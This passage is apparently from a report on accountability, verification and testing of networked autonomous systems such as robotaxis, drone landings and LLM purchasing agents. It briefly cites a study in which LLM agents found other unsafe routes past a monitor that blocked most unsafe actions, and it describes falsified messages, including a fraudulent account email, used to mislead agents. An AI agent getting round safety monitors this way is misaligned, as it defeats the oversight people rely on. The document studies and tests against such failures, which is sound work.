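A single decider is also a single point of failure, because every car that needs an answer stops if that person is ill or busy. The decider may also neglect other people's interests. A supervisor whose employer measures passenger delays has little reason to think about a patient in an ambulance behind the car.

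It is better to keep both safeguards and assign duties to cover the gap. Neither the car waiting in front of the ambulance nor the supervisor could have guaranteed that the car would move, but the company that designed the arrangement could have given the car a fallback that clears the junction without approval. Starting the decision tree with that company's choice closes the gap.

The definition also makes the company responsible for every accident, because the company could always have kept its cars off the road. It is therefore useful for finding outcomes that nobody is responsible for, but not for deciding who should be. People have to decide that by considering who could reasonably have acted, what they knew and what they would have had to give up to act.

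### Holding every participant responsible

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, starts from harms that arise when several harmless actions combine. He proposes that everyone who helped cause such a harm should be fully responsible by default, whether or not they intended it. The purpose is to improve the system, so the process has several steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people and machines that caused it.
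3. Treat each of them as equally and fully responsible.
4. Change the system.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

A party can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Floridi borrows from strict liability, the legal rule that holds some people, such as the keepers of certain animals, responsible for damage without proof of fault.

Two Dutch court cases illustrate when the default should apply. At most two cyclists may ride side by side. In 1948, the Supreme Court ruled that when a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the situation. In 1931, when a fourth boat had moored beside three others where the limit was three, the same court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

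Floridi accepts the objection that his rule may seem unfair to people who intended no harm. He replies in part that some responsibility is tragic, in that people can be responsible for things they could not have avoided. He also requires that everyone know the rule in advance, so they have a reason to restrain themselves and one another. The aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish.

This reply works for the cyclists, who know the rule and can see the third rider arrive. It is much weaker for a remote assistant who answers one robotaxi's question during a power cut. The assistant may know that everyone in the network is responsible but may not know that dozens of other cars are blocking an ambulance. Floridi notes that a young employee risks more by challenging a bad policy than a successful executive does. His rule could also make careful people withdraw while reckless ones carry on.

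He suggests adjusting each party's responsibility to its ability to avoid the harm, which is the part of his proposal most useful for writing a specification. Investigators can first ask everyone in the network for an explanation, then excuse those who had no reasonable way to learn of the danger or correct it. In a robotaxi fleet, they would usually excuse the assistant before the manager who set staffing levels.

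### Whom people blame

Blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operators in her cases made mistakes, but they had only limited control over systems that others had designed and managed.

A clogged filter helped start the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and managers had known for weeks about the trouble with it. During the accident, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they wrongly inferred that there was too much water. Yet less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

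The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American headlines focused on the pilots.

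Elish also discusses the Uber test car, a modified Volvo, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was off while that software drove. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

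Blame can fall on the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' complaints of pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault.

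In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share the driving. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the main driver steers correctly and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver fails to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in. Either driver may be a human or a machine.

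In one study, when only one driver made a mistake, participants on average blamed that driver about equally whether it was human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human and less than a machine that drove alone.

| What happened | Rating of the machine's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Machine drives alone and hits the pedestrian | 75.6 |
| Machine drives badly and the human fails to step in | 59.5 |
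| Human drives badly and the machine fails to step in | 48.5 |

Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. But the difference did not appear in another study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The scenarios were short and invented, and none involved a remote supervisor.

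Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient on faulty machines, and suggest national safety rules instead. Their results also imply that companies have an incentive to add a supervisor who has little chance of preventing an accident, because doing so might reduce the company's share of the blame. Reviewers should therefore ask what a supervisor can do in the time available, as the standard of meaningful human control requires.

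### How British law divides the duties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties in advance. Before approving a vehicle as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching it in order to intervene immediately. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is then responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet this test.

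A robotaxi has nobody on board who is ready to drive, so it also needs a licensed operator, who is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The authorised entity must answer for the car's driving, for example if it goes through a red light, while the operator must answer for the response if the car gets stuck and nobody comes to help. One company may hold both roles.

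The Act also deals with part of the problem Elish describes. Someone who must be on board to take over driving generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The immunity ends if they fail to take over in time after the car signals them to. It covers only people inside the vehicle, so remote assistants have to rely on their employers' rules for protection. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to make the roads safer, not to establish blame.

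Authorised entities and operators commit an offence if they give regulators false safety information or withhold information the law requires. An earlier law lets an injured person claim compensation from the car's insurer without working out which company in the network made the mistake. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The boundary between the two roles is less clear when a supervisor's advice causes an accident. Giving advice is part of the operator's response to a problem, but the car's software decides whether to follow it. The Act leaves the details of operator licensing to regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole system in force in the second half of 2027. Companies should therefore settle the boundary in their contracts.

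### A responsibility table for the robotaxi fleet

Cranefield and Oren find that most definitions of accountability involve someone who gives an account, someone who receives it, and a subject. The table applies these elements to an invented British fleet in which a carmaker is the authorised entity and a separate taxi company is the operator. Everyone named in the third column answers to the regulator.

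| Outcome | Who could have prevented it | Who answers first | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits a cyclist while driving itself | Carmaker, through better software or stricter limits on where the car drives | Carmaker's head of safety | Sensor data and software version |
| Car follows bad advice that its sensors contradicted | Supervisor; carmaker, by making the car reject such advice | Carmaker's head of safety | The advice and the sensor data |
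| Car follows bad advice that it could not check | Supervisor, if the picture was clear; operator, through better screens and training | Operator's head of remote operations | What the supervisor saw, and when the car recorded it |
| Car blocks an ambulance while waiting for an answer | Operator, with more staff or fewer cars; carmaker, with a better fallback | Operator's head of remote operations | Length of the queue and number of staff on duty |
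| Car loses its connection and stops in a junction | Carmaker, with a better fallback | Carmaker's head of safety | Time of the failure and what the car did next |
| Power cut stalls most of the fleet | Operator, by limiting the fleet; carmaker, by reducing requests for help | Operator's chief executive | Who approved the fleet's size, and the outage they planned for |
| Car stops suddenly because of a false ambulance warning | Sender; carmaker, by requiring a signed certificate | Carmaker's head of safety, until investigators find the sender | The message and its signature |

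Several rows of the table list more than one party in the second column. Naming one person to answer first limits the diffusion of responsibility without taking away anyone's power to stop a dangerous action. That person must explain what happened and arrange a remedy, but may then show that someone else was at fault. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: correcting the error, penalising those responsible, compensating the victim and preventing a recurrence. After a blackout like San Francisco's, preventing a recurrence would probably matter most.

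No supervisor appears in the third column. A supervisor who ignores a clear picture should answer to the operator for it, but the company should first explain the screens, the training and the workload. Each person in that column also needs the power to change what they answer for. If the head of remote operations can neither hire staff nor take cars off the road, naming them in the fourth row creates another crumple zone, and the row should name the chief executive instead.

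A named post can also be vacant. In Jiang and Naumov's example, nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair never assigned it to a reviewer, so the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. Each company's chief executive should likewise have a duty to fill the posts in the company's part of the table, and should answer for any row whose post is empty when an accident happens.

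## Checking that the system behaves as specified

Before a system goes into service, somebody has to check whether its ethical specification is right and, separately, whether the system follows it. Holding a person responsible after a car blocks an ambulance does not stop another car from doing the same. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) relates these two checks to the engineering distinction between validation, checking that engineers have built the right system, and verification, checking that they have built it correctly.

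| Method | Checks the specification | Checks the system |
|---|---|---|
| Review by ethicists and the people affected | Yes | Only in the decisions they see |
| Scenarios whose right answer everyone accepts | Yes, in those scenarios | Yes, in those scenarios |
| Model checking | Only if the checked property describes the right outcome | Yes, for every run of a simplified model |
| Tests with deliberate faults | Can reveal gaps | Yes, for the faults tried |
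| Monitoring in service | Yes, if somebody looks at everyone affected | Yes, but only after the event |

### Whether the specification is right

Showing people the rules they will live with and asking for their approval is not a sufficient check. Dennis and Fisher explain why with the example of a smart home programmed to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using harm as a means to a good end. Having the lights on scored −1, because they use power, and having everyone safe scored +10. In a fire at night, the house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. The program counted the lights as a harmful means to a good end, so it ruled out the evacuation.

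Each line of that specification looks sensible, and a resident could easily have approved them all. The fault showed up in a fire scenario, where the house should obviously evacuate people whether it is day or night. The system's developers could not agree on how to fix the fault.

When the right answer is less obvious, a panel can judge the machine's decisions. Winfield and colleagues describe an "ethical Turing test" in which ethicists say whether they would have made the same choices. In one run with five ethicists, agreement ranged from 75% to 100%. They disagreed most about whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind. The panel was small, and the test does not require it to include patients.

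For a networked system, the panel should judge joint actions, because car 2's gentle braking looks wrong to anyone who has not seen what car 3 is doing.

### Proving that an aircraft chooses the least unethical plan

Model checking is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish that a system meets its requirements. A program searches every possible run of a model of the system for one that breaks a stated property. In 2016, Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster used this method to check the ethical choices of an uncrewed aircraft.

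In the study Dennis and Fisher describe, the aircraft had to make an emergency landing and had four possible sites. The ethical concerns, in order of increasing seriousness, were damage to property, damage to the aircraft itself, harm to animals and harm to people.

| Landing site | Concern breached |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Empty public road | Property |
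| Field containing people | People |

The model checker covered all 15 combinations in which at least one site is available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field. This also gave some support to the ordering itself, because the researchers had decided beforehand what they wanted the aircraft to do.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues), describes more of the method. The agent prefers the plan whose worst breach is less serious. If two plans tie, it compares how many breaches each has at that level, then works down through the less serious levels. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. A planner then produces three alternatives.

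| Plan | Concerns it may breach, with their seriousness |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Minimum height rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and, if that fails too, returns to base. In the model, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan could succeed or fail. The researchers checked four properties, one for each concern, which all have roughly this form:

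*Always, if the chosen plan breaches a concern, every untried plan breaches that concern or one at least as serious.*

All four held. Each check covered 54 states of the model and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

These four properties do not guarantee that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. Because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, the properties would also hold for an agent that chose the emergency landing over returning to base, even though the landing adds two more breaches. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can provide this guarantee. A reviewer should therefore check which properties were verified, as well as the result.

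The proof also assumes that the specification is correct. In another of the paper's scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The text ranks hitting the manned aircraft as the most serious outcome, but the printed program lists the ranks in reverse. This is presumably a slip, since the aircraft in the paper turns left. Under the paper's rule, though, an aircraft using the printed ranks would carry straight on, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its policy.

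The proof does not cover the labels that state which concerns each plan might breach, which the researchers wrote by hand. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) shows that the same method can check a consequence engine. That proof covers the choice between predicted outcomes, but not whether the predictions are right.

### What breaks when there are several machines

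The most obvious difficulty is the size of the model. Three independent copies of a 54-state aircraft have up to 54³ = 157,464 combined states. If each of the six one-way links between them has three states (idle, carrying a message, or having just lost one), the total rises by a factor of 3⁶ to about 115 million. Many of these states can never occur, and good tools skip some of the rest, but the contents and ages of real messages add more states, and the number of joint actions grows in the same way.

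A separate proof for each braking car would not rule out a collision, so the property being checked has to describe the cars' joint result, such as "nobody collides if some combination of braking would prevent it".

Another weakness is that the aircraft's properties concern what the agent believes. Even if the paying agent were proved never to pay an account it believes to be false, the fraudster would still get the money if the agent believed the account was genuine. The model needs to represent the account's true owner separately from the agent's belief about who owns it, and to include messages that make that belief false.

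Recent work gives guarantees for parts of this problem. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) offers a language for specifying who sends what to whom, so that designers can prove before the system runs that its agents will never get stuck waiting for one another. It explicitly leaves out whether the agents' outputs are correct. AgentVerify, in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), treats the language model as a component with unpredictable output and checks the software around it. This approach suits hard limits well. For example, a company could prove that no payment to a new account leaves without a clerk's confirmation, whatever the model writes.

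*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon and Katoen, 2026) considers conditions closer to those on a road. It studies whether a group of agents can meet a requirement when each has only partial information, other agents may be hostile, and the estimated probabilities of events may be wrong. The results mainly establish how much computation such checks need under different assumptions.

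A lighter option is to check messages while the system runs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) does this for negotiating agents, and notes that such checks prove less than exploring all the system's states. But stopping bad actions one at a time may not make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. In one study it cites, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. On one benchmark, when language models translated requirements into a formal planning language, they got the meaning right only 25% to 34% of the time, so a person has to check the translation before anyone relies on a proof based on it. Dantas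 and colleagues rate the evidence for most of the field's main findings, including these, as very weak.

### Damaging the messages on purpose

Proofs about a model need support from tests of the running system. The most useful tests here delay, drop or falsify messages and change a machine's autonomy during a task. The table gives examples for the three cases.

| Fault | Braking cars | Robotaxi | Purchasing agents |
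|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Car 3 starts braking after 1.0 seconds, then 1.1 | An approval arrives after the gap in traffic has closed | A cancellation arrives after the payment order |
| Drop | The warning reaches only one of the following cars | The link fails while the car waits for an answer | The summary arrives without the sender's address |
| Falsify | A car with worn brakes reports good ones | A private car claims to be an ambulance | An email in the supplier's name gives a new account |
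| Change autonomy | Car 2 loses its cooperative mode while braking | The link returns with an old instruction still in the queue | The approver logs off with a payment pending |

The last row needs particular care over timing. Testers should cut and restore the link at many points between a request and the end of the requested action, because the rules are likely to have gaps at the handover. At every moment, exactly one party should have authority to decide, and no expired instruction should take effect.

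*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on such faults. The researchers damaged messages between language-model agents in 100 tasks, including website administration and software repair. They ran each task with and without the fault to separate the damage it caused from ordinary failures. They also checked whether each fault had taken effect, and found that 318 of the 16,200 planned faults had not, because the run ended first. Without this check, some of those would have been counted as passes or failures.

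About 80% of the 15,882 faults that took effect ended in failure. A fifth of the failures with complete records were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. The proportion depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Message arrives with part of its content missing | 76.2% |
| Message arrives with its meaning changed | 26.3% |
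| Old message arrives in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| Evidence never arrives, or misses its deadline | 0% |

A tester who only unplugs cables will therefore miss the most deceptive faults. (Zhou and colleagues counted some runs as failures because the supporting evidence was missing, even though the final answer was right. This overstates the number of wrong answers, but it is a fair standard for a system that has to justify its decisions.)

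When the agent that gathered the evidence also sent it directly to the agent making the decision, 53% of runs with faults succeeded, compared with about 3% in the other two arrangements. That average overstates the benefit of the extra route, because five of the six fault types occurred just after this route branched off. The route made almost no difference for faults that came earlier. The result is compatible with the finding that densely linked agents spread one another's mistakes, since the extra route carried original evidence.

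### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than *p*, testers need enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5% or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

| Failures rarer than | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
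| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

To be 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* trials in a row without a failure. A system that fails at least that often would pass that many trials by luck no more than one time in twenty. If a trial fails and engineers change the software, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

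Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. At that rate, a fleet whose cars send 300 requests for help an hour would mishandle one about every 33 hours. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it does not work for fraud, because a criminal who finds the one email in 10,000 that deceives the purchasing team will send it again.

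### Failures that share a cause

The formula treats each trial as an independent chance to fail, but 300 robotaxis driving in one city on one day share a single chance of meeting a power cut.

Suppose an outage that stalls every car occurs on one day in 1,000. If the company tests 300 cars on a single day, it has a 99.9% chance of seeing no such outage. An analyst who treated the cars as independent would put that chance at 74%, and would find the clean result more reassuring than it is. To show that such outages are rarer than one day in 1,000, the company would have to drive for 2,995 days (more than eight years) without one.

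Averages also hide the difference in harm. If each car broke down independently at a rate of once per 1,000 days, an average of 0.3 cars would stall each day, the same as with the outage. But independent breakdowns would almost never stall ten cars on the same day, while the outage stalls all 300 at once. Charisi and colleagues suggest judging safety by the severity of accidents and the number of people involved, as well as by how often accidents occur, and the fleet example supports this.

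Spare routes likewise fail when a fault affects all of them. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues added checks that let agents reject damaged evidence and fetch it again. Along a single chain, all 18 runs succeeded when the fault damaged only the first delivery, but none succeeded when it also damaged the replacement. With an extra route, all 18 runs succeeded even when both deliveries were damaged, but none succeeded when the fault affected every route.

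The remedy is to cause the shared failure in a test instead of waiting for it to happen. After the San Francisco blackout, any robotaxi operator should simulate one across its whole fleet. The test shows how the fleet would behave in an outage, and nobody has to estimate how often outages happen.

### Reconstructing a joint decision

To learn from a test or an accident, an investigator must be able to work out what happened. The roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, which continuously stores its sensor data and relevant internal states. For car 2, an ordinary recorder might show braking at 4.6 m/s². An ethical black box should also show which alternatives the car compared and what it predicted for each.

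A joint decision needs more than three such boxes. Investigators must be able to match the records, so each machine should store:

- every message as its sender sent it and as its receiver got it, with a shared identifier
- what the receiver accepted from the message and what it did as a result
- its autonomy level at the time, and who had authority over it
- the versions of its software, ethical weights and norms
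- its clock reading, with an estimate of the error.

Keeping both the sent and received copies of a message makes it possible to tell whether an error arose in transit or with the sender. *PCM* (2026) proposes that messages between agents carry signed log records to support each claim they make. In the fraud, such records would lead the paying agent to the original email but would not prove that the supplier wrote it.

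Clocks that disagree can make a record look impossible. Suppose car 1 logs a warning as sent at 100 milliseconds, and car 3 logs it as received at 80. Car 3 replies at 90 by its own clock, and car 1 logs the reply as received at 150. No message can arrive before it is sent, so car 3's clock must be between 20 and 60 milliseconds behind car 1's, and the warning took at most 40 milliseconds to arrive.

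On Motional's link, messages take 220 milliseconds longer to reach the remote staff than to return. Investigators often estimate the difference between two machines' clocks by assuming that messages take equally long in each direction, which on a link like this would make the estimate wrong by 110 milliseconds. That error could lead them to blame a supervisor for a delay in the network. Machines should therefore compare clocks regularly in normal operation and log the result.

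The standard IEEE 7001, which was still a draft when Winfield and colleagues wrote their overview, sets levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 separately for different groups, including users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At one level a user can ask why the machine has just done something, and at a higher level what it would do in some other situation. A specifier can use the levels to require more transparency for investigators than for bystanders. But three cars could each earn a high level and still keep logs that nobody can match up with each other, so the specification should also require that the logs can be combined into a joint record.

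ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on the ethics of road safety for autonomous vehicles. It lists issues that manufacturers should consider when designing how a vehicle makes decisions, and provides a procedure for self-certifying that they have addressed those issues. It does not prescribe the right decisions or the technical method. Compliance is therefore evidence that the manufacturer thought about the specification, but not that the specification is right or that the vehicle follows it.

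### Signs of failure when every machine passes

Some failures will get past all these checks and will not show up in the machines' own test results. The table lists signs that an operator can look for while the system is in use.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The same people keep bearing the risk, such as passengers in rear cars | The plan lowers total harm at one group's expense |
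| Complaints come from outsiders, such as ambulance crews | The specification left them out |
| Supervisors approve almost everything | Approval has become routine, or the screen hides the reasons to refuse |
| Right results rest on wrong evidence | A spare route is hiding a fault |
| Near misses cluster after handovers and reconnections | The rules for changing autonomy have a gap |
| Many machines make the same choice at once | The system lacks a shared limit |
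| Two machines' logs disagree about which had to give way | The norm is ambiguous, or a message was lost |

The fourth sign is easy to miss because the run can still succeed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, every run with a fault and an extra route succeeded, but in 97% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

Most of these signs appear only when somebody combines records from the whole system, so the operator should give a named person that job and the authority to take machines out of service. Some signs also need a follow-up test. If supervisors have approved the last 500 requests, for example, the operator can add a few simulated requests that should be refused and count how many the supervisors approve.
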